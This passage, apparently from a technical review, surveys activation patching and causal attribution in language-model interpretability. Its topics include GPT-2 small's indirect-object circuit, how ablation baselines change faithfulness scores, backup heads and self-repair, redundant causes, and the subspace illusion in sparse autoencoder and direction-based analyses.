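Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. They took a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary", and a second sentence with three unrelated names in the same grammatical positions. They then ran the model on the first sentence, but replaced what one attention head sent along chosen routes with what it would have sent on the second. This method, called path patching, let them find the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

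They found 26 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Number of heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
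| Backup name movers | 8 | take over if the name movers are disabled |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more.

Wang and colleagues did not treat MLPs as variables. If a head affected the output through an MLP, they counted this as a direct effect of the head. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the heads do when the MLPs are working normally.

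To test the circuit, they replaced every other head's output with its mean over sentences with three different names. A mean over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. The circuit alone gave a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness.

A high faithfulness score doesn't establish that these are the right heads. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26 heads did. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and for some sets of heads the two logit differences then differed by as much as 3.09.

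Some of their evidence does not depend on any ablation baseline. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating the correct name, "Mary", as well should make errors more common. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

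### Different prompts reveal different heads

Zhang and Nanda also studied this task by corrupting the names and then restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
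| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise on second "John" | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on second "John" | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names for "Mary" and first "John" | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names for "Mary" and first "John" | probability | 9.9 | none |

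Changing the second "John" mostly reveals heads that determine which name to avoid, while changing the other two names reveals the name movers and their negative counterparts. The results are compatible because the corruptions change different information. Heimersheim and Nanda list several more corruptions of the same sentence. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout changes the right answer to "John" but leaves the indirect object in the same position. This swap therefore reveals components that track which name is the indirect object, but not those that track only its position.

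Head 11.10 goes undetected because of a flaw in the metric. Probability, unlike logit difference, cannot fall below zero. Replacing "John" with "Mary" leaves the original correct answer with a probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Restoring head 11.10 lowers it by 2.2 points, just short of the 2.7 needed for detection.

The findings on head 0.10 contradict each other. When the prompt is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by probability, the head seems to hurt the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The result with noise is probably wrong. The head is in the model's first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely destroyed its usual attention pattern. Noise also disrupted later layers. Restoring the S-inhibition heads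 recovered the full logit difference after a token swap, but only about half of it after noise.

Every head in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit, but no single experiment found all 26.

### How faithfulness depends on the test

The circuit consists of particular connections between heads, but the 87% score came from a test that replaced whole heads, so heads inside the circuit could still exchange information through connections outside it. Miller and colleagues instead replaced every connection outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies. This is the closest test of the original claim, yet the median score was well over 100%. On most prompts, the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so the ablation must have removed something that normally reduces that advantage.

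Replacing activations with values from individual three-name sentences, rather than with the mean, generally lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Depending on the combination of choices, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, where it ranked the wrong name above the right one.

The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after converting to percentages. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first, and found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model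 much better on average than on individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues refute any reading of 87% as the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains regardless of how it is tested. They did not propose a different set of heads, so they do not contradict the claim about which heads take part.

They illustrate the point with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out if its activation is replaced with one from another input, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had counted leaving it out as an error by three circuit-finding algorithms. But the algorithms used values from other inputs, and all three recovered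 the circuit perfectly when judged by that baseline.

A circuit for factual recall in the language model Pythia-2.8B was just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. The model had to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation outside the circuit left accuracy far higher than replacing the same activations with ones from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Those replacements supplied evidence for a wrong answer and lowered accuracy to 0%.

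### Consistency and specificity in newer models

Researchers found the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small largely by hand. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits automatically from five newer models with two to four billion parameters. They used six tasks, including indirect object identification, arithmetic and science questions.

They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate the effect of patching every component without running each patch. Both multiply the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that component. For each prompt, the researchers kept the top 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

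They asked whether the same components recur across prompts (consistency), and whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity). The last two columns give the difference in lost accuracy, in percentage points:

| Units and method | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Specificity, zero ablation | Specificity, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
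| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but barely specific to a task. Circuits of neurons are more specific, though they are inconsistent. Two researchers who each reported only one of these levels could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether tasks have their own circuits.

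The contrast in specificity remained when the researchers switched from zero to mean ablation, as did the finding that most circuits matter more than random components of the same number and type. The rerun ablated the circuits they had already found, so it could not test whether a different baseline would have led to different circuits. It also could not affect consistency, which they measured without ablation.

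Which components were in the circuit varied much more. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), the circuits of heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Indirect object identification was an exception at the neuron level, because removing its circuit did not change accuracy. A similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, used sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions in activation space. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts again did not change accuracy, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features selecting the name vary by prompt.

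### Heads or MLP layers?

The studies differ in almost every choice:

| Study | Variables | Baseline | Metric | Named causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | residual stream; blocks of ten MLP or attention layers | noise on the subject | probability | middle MLP layers at the subject's last token |
| Zhang and Nanda, facts | MLP layers, singly or in blocks | noise or another subject | probability, logit difference | middle MLP layers with noise, no clear peak with swaps |
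| Hase and colleagues | weights of one or several MLP layers | noise, for the tracing | probability of the new answer | none; tracing does not predict the best layer to edit |
| Wang and colleagues | heads at particular tokens | three-name sentences | logit difference | 26 heads |
| Zhang and Nanda, names | single heads | noise or other names | probability, logit difference, KL divergence | various subsets of the 26 heads |
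| Miller and colleagues | heads or connections | three-name sentences, mean or individual | share of logit difference | none new; they tested the 26-head circuit |
| Li and Subramani | heads and MLP layers, or neurons | altered prompts to find circuits; zero or mean to test them | accuracy | mostly shared components, or task-specific neurons |

For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, 95% of the components in the EAP-IG circuit are MLP layers. The 26-head circuit comes from a different model and could not have included an MLP, so it does not contradict this result. But the RelP circuit is 81% attention heads, even though it is for the same task and model and uses the same altered prompts.

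That disagreement is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the direction of patching, since EAP-IG approximates putting corrupted activations into the clean run and RelP approximates the reverse. The rest would be approximation error in at least one method. Patching each component exactly, in both directions, would separate the two explanations, and Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and MLP layers in total to patch.

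## Backup components and redundant causes

Even exact patching of every component, in both directions, tests components one at a time. If a second component does the same job, or takes over when the first is removed, changing either one alone may leave the output unchanged. The but-for test fails in the same way when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, because the bottle would still break if only one of them threw. Three equations are enough to reproduce this failure in a network.

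### A backup in three equations

Let s be the input, P a primary component, B its backup and y the output:

P = s
B = max(0, s − P)
y = P + B

With s = 1, P is 1, B is 0 and y is 1. If we set P to 0, B rises to max(0, 1 − 0) = 1, so y is still 1. If we set P to 0 and also freeze B at 0, its value in the original run, y falls to 0.

The second experiment is Halpern's 2015 test, with B held at its actual value as the contingency. Removing P then eliminates the output, so P = 1 is an actual cause of y reaching 1. B = 0 is not a cause, because B can't go below 0 and raising it only raises y. These verdicts for P and B match those for Suzy and Billy, respectively. The first experiment measures the total effect of removing P, which is 0, while the second measures the direct effect, which is −1.

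In preemption, as here, one cause keeps the other from acting. In overdetermination, both act at once. To model that, replace B with a duplicate, Q = s, and let y = max(P, Q):

| Network | Nothing changed | P removed | P removed, other component frozen | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P with backup B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P with duplicate Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Freezing the duplicate at its actual value of 1 doesn't make the output depend on P. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is therefore P and the duplicate together, as with the pair in the three-variable rock-throwing model. A researcher who ablates P alone sees no effect in either network, and would also see none if P did nothing.

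### Why single tests miss causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes because it mostly intervenes on single components. Redundancy is common in neural networks, which is why engineers can often delete many of a model's weights with little loss of performance. Redundant components can detect different things. For example, one neuron might detect geography terms and another political terms, while either alone could push a later neuron most of the way to the flat top of its response curve. The two would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries.

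Mueller writes that simple ablation finds the primary component in a case of preemption and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partially, but in the three-equation network it compensates completely, so ablating P reveals neither component.

One of Mueller's remedies is to inject high activations into inactive components as well as ablate active ones. When s = 0, setting either P or B to 1 raises y to 1. Denoising would find only P, because B's value in the clean run is 0. However, injection also picks out components that could produce the output but never do.

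Mueller also argues that effects often don't carry through a chain, as with the boulder that made the hiker duck. The evidence is a case study of Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to sparse autoencoder features, including a succession feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their circuit had no inputs to that feature because they had measured effects only on the model's answer.

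Mueller reran their method with the succession feature's own activation as the output metric. This revealed features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The earlier run had missed these causes because of its metric, not because of redundancy. The new metric also picked up features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect the sample of texts more than how the model continues a list.

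In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. But researchers had already documented preemption in two models.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first case while checking their circuit for identifying indirect objects. They removed all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

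McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct effect on the top answer changed. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation.

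Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model has backups even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

A network can appear to compensate for a removed component even when no other component takes over its job. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reacts by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The network appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, and the first component still passes the but-for test. Rushing and Nanda also trace part of self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, so removing one component can change the effect of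 every other.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works by releasing such a counterweight. They studied true-or-false judgments in four language models. They shifted the verdict-carrying neurons in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, rather than deleting them. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads of the indirect object circuit. Seven responded in proportion, all of them counterweights.

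A proportional response does not rule out a backup, since B in the three-equation network contributes nothing when P is 1 and rises linearly as P falls. But the experiments show that the amount of apparent repair depends on the baseline. Suppose a neuron is at 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. On the true statement, zero ablation moves the neuron three times as far as swapping in its value from the false statement would. On the false statement, zero ablation moves the neuron from 4 to 0, further from its value on the true statement, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

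How the loss of a component triggers its backup is also unclear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in the language model Pythia-410M, backup heads contributed more after the researchers removed the retrieval heads, but not after they cut only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads.

The eight backup name movers are not all backups in the same sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect with the name movers present and with them ablated. Head 10.2 behaved like a backup, as its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 switched from working against the correct answer (−0.36) to supporting it (+0.24). But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect in both conditions, so they were already contributing before the ablation.

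The same experiments show how much redundancy can hide the effect of a primary component. Putting the clean output of name mover 9.9 into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest increase for any head. Removing that output from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29.

### Searching for backups after removing the primary heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this comparison into a search method. For each remaining head, they measured how much ablating it changes the model's output with the name movers present and with them removed, then ranked the heads by the increase. In the three-equation network, removing B changes y by 0 while P is present and by 1 once P is gone. Removing a component that does nothing changes y by 0 both times. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component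 can receive identical scores from any method that tests each component only in the intact model. The duplicate Q would score the same as B, so their method finds both kinds of redundancy but doesn't distinguish them.

Without using the published labels, the method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94.1% of the time in GPT-2 small, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance, when the heads removed were other sets of three whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

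Gong and colleagues also ran the frozen test. After removing the three name movers, they held eight other heads at their outputs from the intact run:

| Intervention | Average logit difference | Change from intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 | −0.28 |
| Same, with eight random heads frozen | 2.02 | −0.55 |
| Same, with the eight documented backups frozen | 1.72 | −0.85 |
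| Same, with the method's top eight heads frozen | 1.39 | −1.18 |

Freezing the documented backups triples the measured effect of the name movers, and freezing the heads the method chose quadruples it. The figure for random heads varied widely between runs. Even in the last row, the model scores "Mary" higher on average. The frozen test therefore shows that the name movers were a cause of the size of the lead for "Mary", but these averages don't show that they caused "Mary" to rank first.

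The search also improved the circuit by Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which requires a circuit to respond to damage as the full model does. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the responses of the full model and a circuit without backups differed by 0.47. Adding the documented backups reduced the gap to 0.30, and adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24.

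The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The method's scores agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it chose completed a circuit better than random heads. They also beat a stronger control, each model's next most likely candidates, in five of the eight.

### Separate groups of neurons that flip the same answer

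Redundancy also affects causal claims about groups of components. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to produce such a change, and whether removing different neurons could also produce it.

Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer counted as flipped if the logit for "Simba" exceeded the logit for "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

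| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of smallest flipping subset | Flipped questions with two separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. In the last column, the two subsets share no neuron, yet patching either one is enough.

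Each subset passes the but-for test for the original answer, because changing it stops the model from answering "Scar". This makes the case different from a backup and closer to a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match. Each subset must contain an actual cause of the original answer, so there are at least two causes, and a paper that reports only one subset has not found the only cause.

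The model's confidence probably explains much of the pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons reverse it, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups that each do so. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, so any two groups of eight must share at least four. In Yavuz's results, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

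The search covered only 12 preselected neurons per question, so where it found no separate groups, some may still exist among other neurons. Yavuz also identified the separate groups by their logits, without checking that the model would write "Simba". Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question removed 85% to 92% of the typical lead, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the other one.

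### What single patches cannot distinguish

Suppose a researcher doesn't know the equation for y in the backup network, and tries to infer it by setting P or B, one at a time, to values between 0 and 1. Setting P lets B respond, so B is always 1 − P. Setting B leaves P at 1. Both of these equations fit every result:

y = P + B
y = P + B + (P − 1)(P + B − 1)

The extra term is zero whenever P = 1 or B = 1 − P, and single patches produce only these combinations. But if P and B are both 0, the first equation gives 0 and the second gives 1. Single patches therefore can't show whether P passes the frozen test, but joint patching can, because it sets both components in the same run.

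Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which terms can go undetected in this way. If one component depends linearly on the other, even a product of two variables can, as above. A cubic equation in two variables has 10 coefficients, but single patches supply only 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the possibilities untested. With five variables, they supply 16 constraints for 56 coefficients, which leaves 71% untested. If the connection passes through a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and if it passes through a softmax, no polynomial term can.

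Those results are for idealised connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, no cubic interaction was completely invisible under single patching. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching as under single patching.

They then tested whether a head's measured effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. The later head was a name mover in GPT-2 small, and the earlier one was an S-inhibition head, which steers name movers away from "John". If u and v are replacement outputs for the earlier and later heads, and Y is the logit difference, the change in the name mover's effect is

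T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean)] − [Y(clean, v) − Y(clean, clean)]

Single patches generally don't supply the two runs in the first bracket. Across 31 combinations of heads and prompts, the median size of T, averaged over 256 pairs of replacement outputs, was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest T in a typical case was 17.4%. The researchers repeated the test on 24 new prompts, and the results met the size limits they had set in advance. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, so they describe the finding as exploratory.

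The small figure is not evidence against self-repair. In the equation y = P + B, changing B has the same effect whatever P is, so T is always 0, even though B fully offsets the removal of P. The compensation comes from B's own equation, which the experiment overrides by forcing both outputs. For the same reason, Kadu and colleagues' experiment did not test whether S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name mover writes, as Wang and colleagues think they do.

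### Does freezing a backup create an impossible state?

Freezing B at 0 while P is 0 and s is 1 violates B's equation, so the network could never reach that state by itself. A critic might say the result applies to a different network.

Ordinary ablation has the same problem, since P always equals s without an intervention and so is never 0 when s is 1. McGrath and colleagues note that the Hydra effect protects a model against damage that never occurs in use. In the three-equation network, the frozen run is arguably more normal than the ordinary ablation. B is 0 on every input and becomes 1 only when P is ablated. If B is frozen while P is ablated, both are 0, as they are when the input is 0.

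The objection is stronger in a real model. The documented backups contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact run, so freezing them preserves some information about "Mary". Later layers then receive that information together with altered outputs from the name movers, a combination that may not occur on any real prompt. Researchers can check whether later neurons stay within their usual ranges, as Liu and Chen did for other interventions, and whether the result holds when they freeze a different set of heads. If either check fails, the frozen run may provide little evidence about how the model normally works.

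Leaving the backup free to respond when a head is removed measures how well the network copes with damage. An engineer who wants to delete the head needs that measurement, because the backup will still be there afterwards. The measurement is less suited to explaining why the intact model answered "Mary", which gives more reason to freeze the backup, since it had not taken over in that run.

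## Neurons, directions and learned features as variables

Tests for backups change or freeze whole heads and neurons. A researcher can instead treat a combination of activations, such as the sum of two neurons' activations, as one variable. Under that choice, something that counted as a cause may no longer count as one, even though the network and its output stay the same.

### How a change of coordinates changes the causes

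Suppose an output is the sum of two neurons, y = n₁ + n₂, with n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 1. We can describe the same activations by their sum, s = n₁ + n₂, and their difference, d = n₁ − n₂. Then y = s, and d does not appear in the equation.

| Set to 0 | Held fixed | n₁ | n₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| n₁ | n₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| n₂ | n₁ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| s | d | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| d | s | 2 | 2 | 4 |
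| n₂ | s | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both neurons are causes of y being 4. When the variables are the sum and the difference, only the sum is a cause. In the last row, neuron n₂ is paired with s instead of n₁ and is no longer a cause, because holding the sum at 4 means n₁ must change to offset the loss of n₂. To define an intervention, a researcher therefore has to specify both the mixture of neurons to change and what stays fixed.

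This is a translation between sets of variables, like describing two particles by mixtures of their positions. Some parts of a transformer give a reason to prefer one set. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and an output matrix then mixes the results. If the function replaces negative numbers with 0, neurons at (1, −1) become (1, 0). Applying it instead to their sum and difference, (0, 2), would leave the neurons at (1, −1). The result depends on whether the function is applied to individual neurons or to mixtures of them, so researchers call the neurons a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function, which is why rotating it makes no difference.

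Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters for circuits that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs, which the output matrix produces by mixing the same neurons' activations.

### Five kinds of unit

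| Unit | How researchers obtain it | Reason to use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | given by the architecture | does a different kind of work from attention | many tasks share it |
| Attention head | given by the architecture | moves information between tokens in its own pattern | several heads may carry one piece of information |
| Neuron | given by the architecture | the non-linear function acts on each one separately | often responds to unrelated things |
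| Linear direction | a search for a mixture of activations with a chosen effect | can capture information spread over many neurons | the search may create the effect |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | a second network that learns to rebuild activations | people can often describe what activates it | depends on the autoencoder's size and training data |

Li and Subramani give an example of the first difficulty. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six of their tasks had 14 MLP layers and three attention heads in common.

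*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of locating a variable such as the position of a name. The best was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching that direction changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further improvements from methods that use non-linear functions of the activations. Trained directions unsurprisingly do well, because the benchmark scores them on the kind of effect they were trained to produce. Their success doesn't show whether the model uses those directions when nobody intervenes.

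### Autoencoders of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of features f and then rebuilds x from them:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ keeps most features at 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error of x̂ plus a penalty on active features. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in activation space. Researchers choose the number of features, and some hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true units.

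Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small, then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. A feature that made the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of activations more accurate had supplied missing information, while one that made it less accurate had duplicated information the autoencoder already captured.

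Features usually helped if their directions had a similarity below 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction) to every feature in the smaller autoencoder. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657, or 43%, had no match above 0.7 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When that feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. A researcher using only the smaller autoencoder could not have identified the "make sure" feature as a cause.

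Other features split in larger autoencoders. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Features can also combine. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the penalty favours them once the autoencoder has room. A claim that blueness caused an output can be tested directly only with the six features, because removing "blue" leaves "square" in place, whereas removing "blue square" removes both the colour and the shape.

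Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These smaller units resembled the features of ordinary autoencoders of similar size. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is partial. It also describes the geometry of the directions, not their effects on behaviour, so GPT-2 might still use the Einstein direction as a single unit.

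Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that if no set of features is canonical, the decomposition is arbitrary and attributing causal effects to individual features is unjustified. This goes too far, because more than half of the 1,536 features did have a close match in the smaller autoencoder, which would be very unlikely if the directions were arbitrary. And if removing a feature changes the answer, that effect is real even if another autoencoder would divide the activation differently. The findings do rule out calling the feature *the* cause. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a set of features can be interpretable without being unique, and that automatically written descriptions can score well even for random structure.

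The training text matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations but that failed to generalise to web text.

### The subspace illusion

Searching for a direction by its effect avoids having to choose a dictionary, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (1, 0) on one input and (−1, 0) on another, and the output is simply the second activation. The output is 0 on both inputs. Now patch the first input along the direction (1, 1), using the second input's value:

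1. The activations' sum is 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so the patch must lower the sum by 2.
2. It does this by moving along (1, 1), which lowers both activations by 1.
3. The result is (0, −1), and the output falls from 0 to −1.

Patching the first activation alone gives (−1, 0), and patching the second alone leaves (1, 0). Neither changes the output, nor does replacing both together. Patching along the direction changes the output because it combines an activation that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but never varies. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first part disconnected and the second dormant, and describes the result as an interpretability illusion.

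They found a case in GPT-2 small. To identify the indirect object, the model uses information about which name came first. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write this information and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in its neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the two names swapped, trying to make the model choose the wrong name:

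| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

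A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on that disconnected space, unlike the effect of the residual stream direction. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three name movers don't use that part to compute where they attend.

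The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in its neurons, and its effect was even stronger. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence of what the layer does, because one exists whatever the layer has learned.

Fact editing shows the same pattern. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that ROME edits closely resembled interventions along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the interventions scored less than 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where edits succeed.

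### Is it an illusion?

In the two-activation example, what counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. Let S be the sum of the activations and D the first minus the second. The output is (S − D)/2, which equals the second activation. S and D are both 1 on the first input and both −1 on the second, so their effects cancel and the output is 0 on both inputs. Patching along (1, 1) changes S from 1 to −1 but leaves D at 1, so the effects no longer cancel. S = 1 is therefore an actual cause of the output being 0 when the variables are S and D, but the first activation is not a cause when the variables are the original activations, because the output depends only on the second.

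In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that linear algebra has no preferred basis, so the directions at issue are facts about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that a rotation makes the illusory direction in their own small example look like the genuine one.

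Wu and colleagues also argue that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In that small example, an input x produces three activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the signal, so patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder raises the output only to 1.8.

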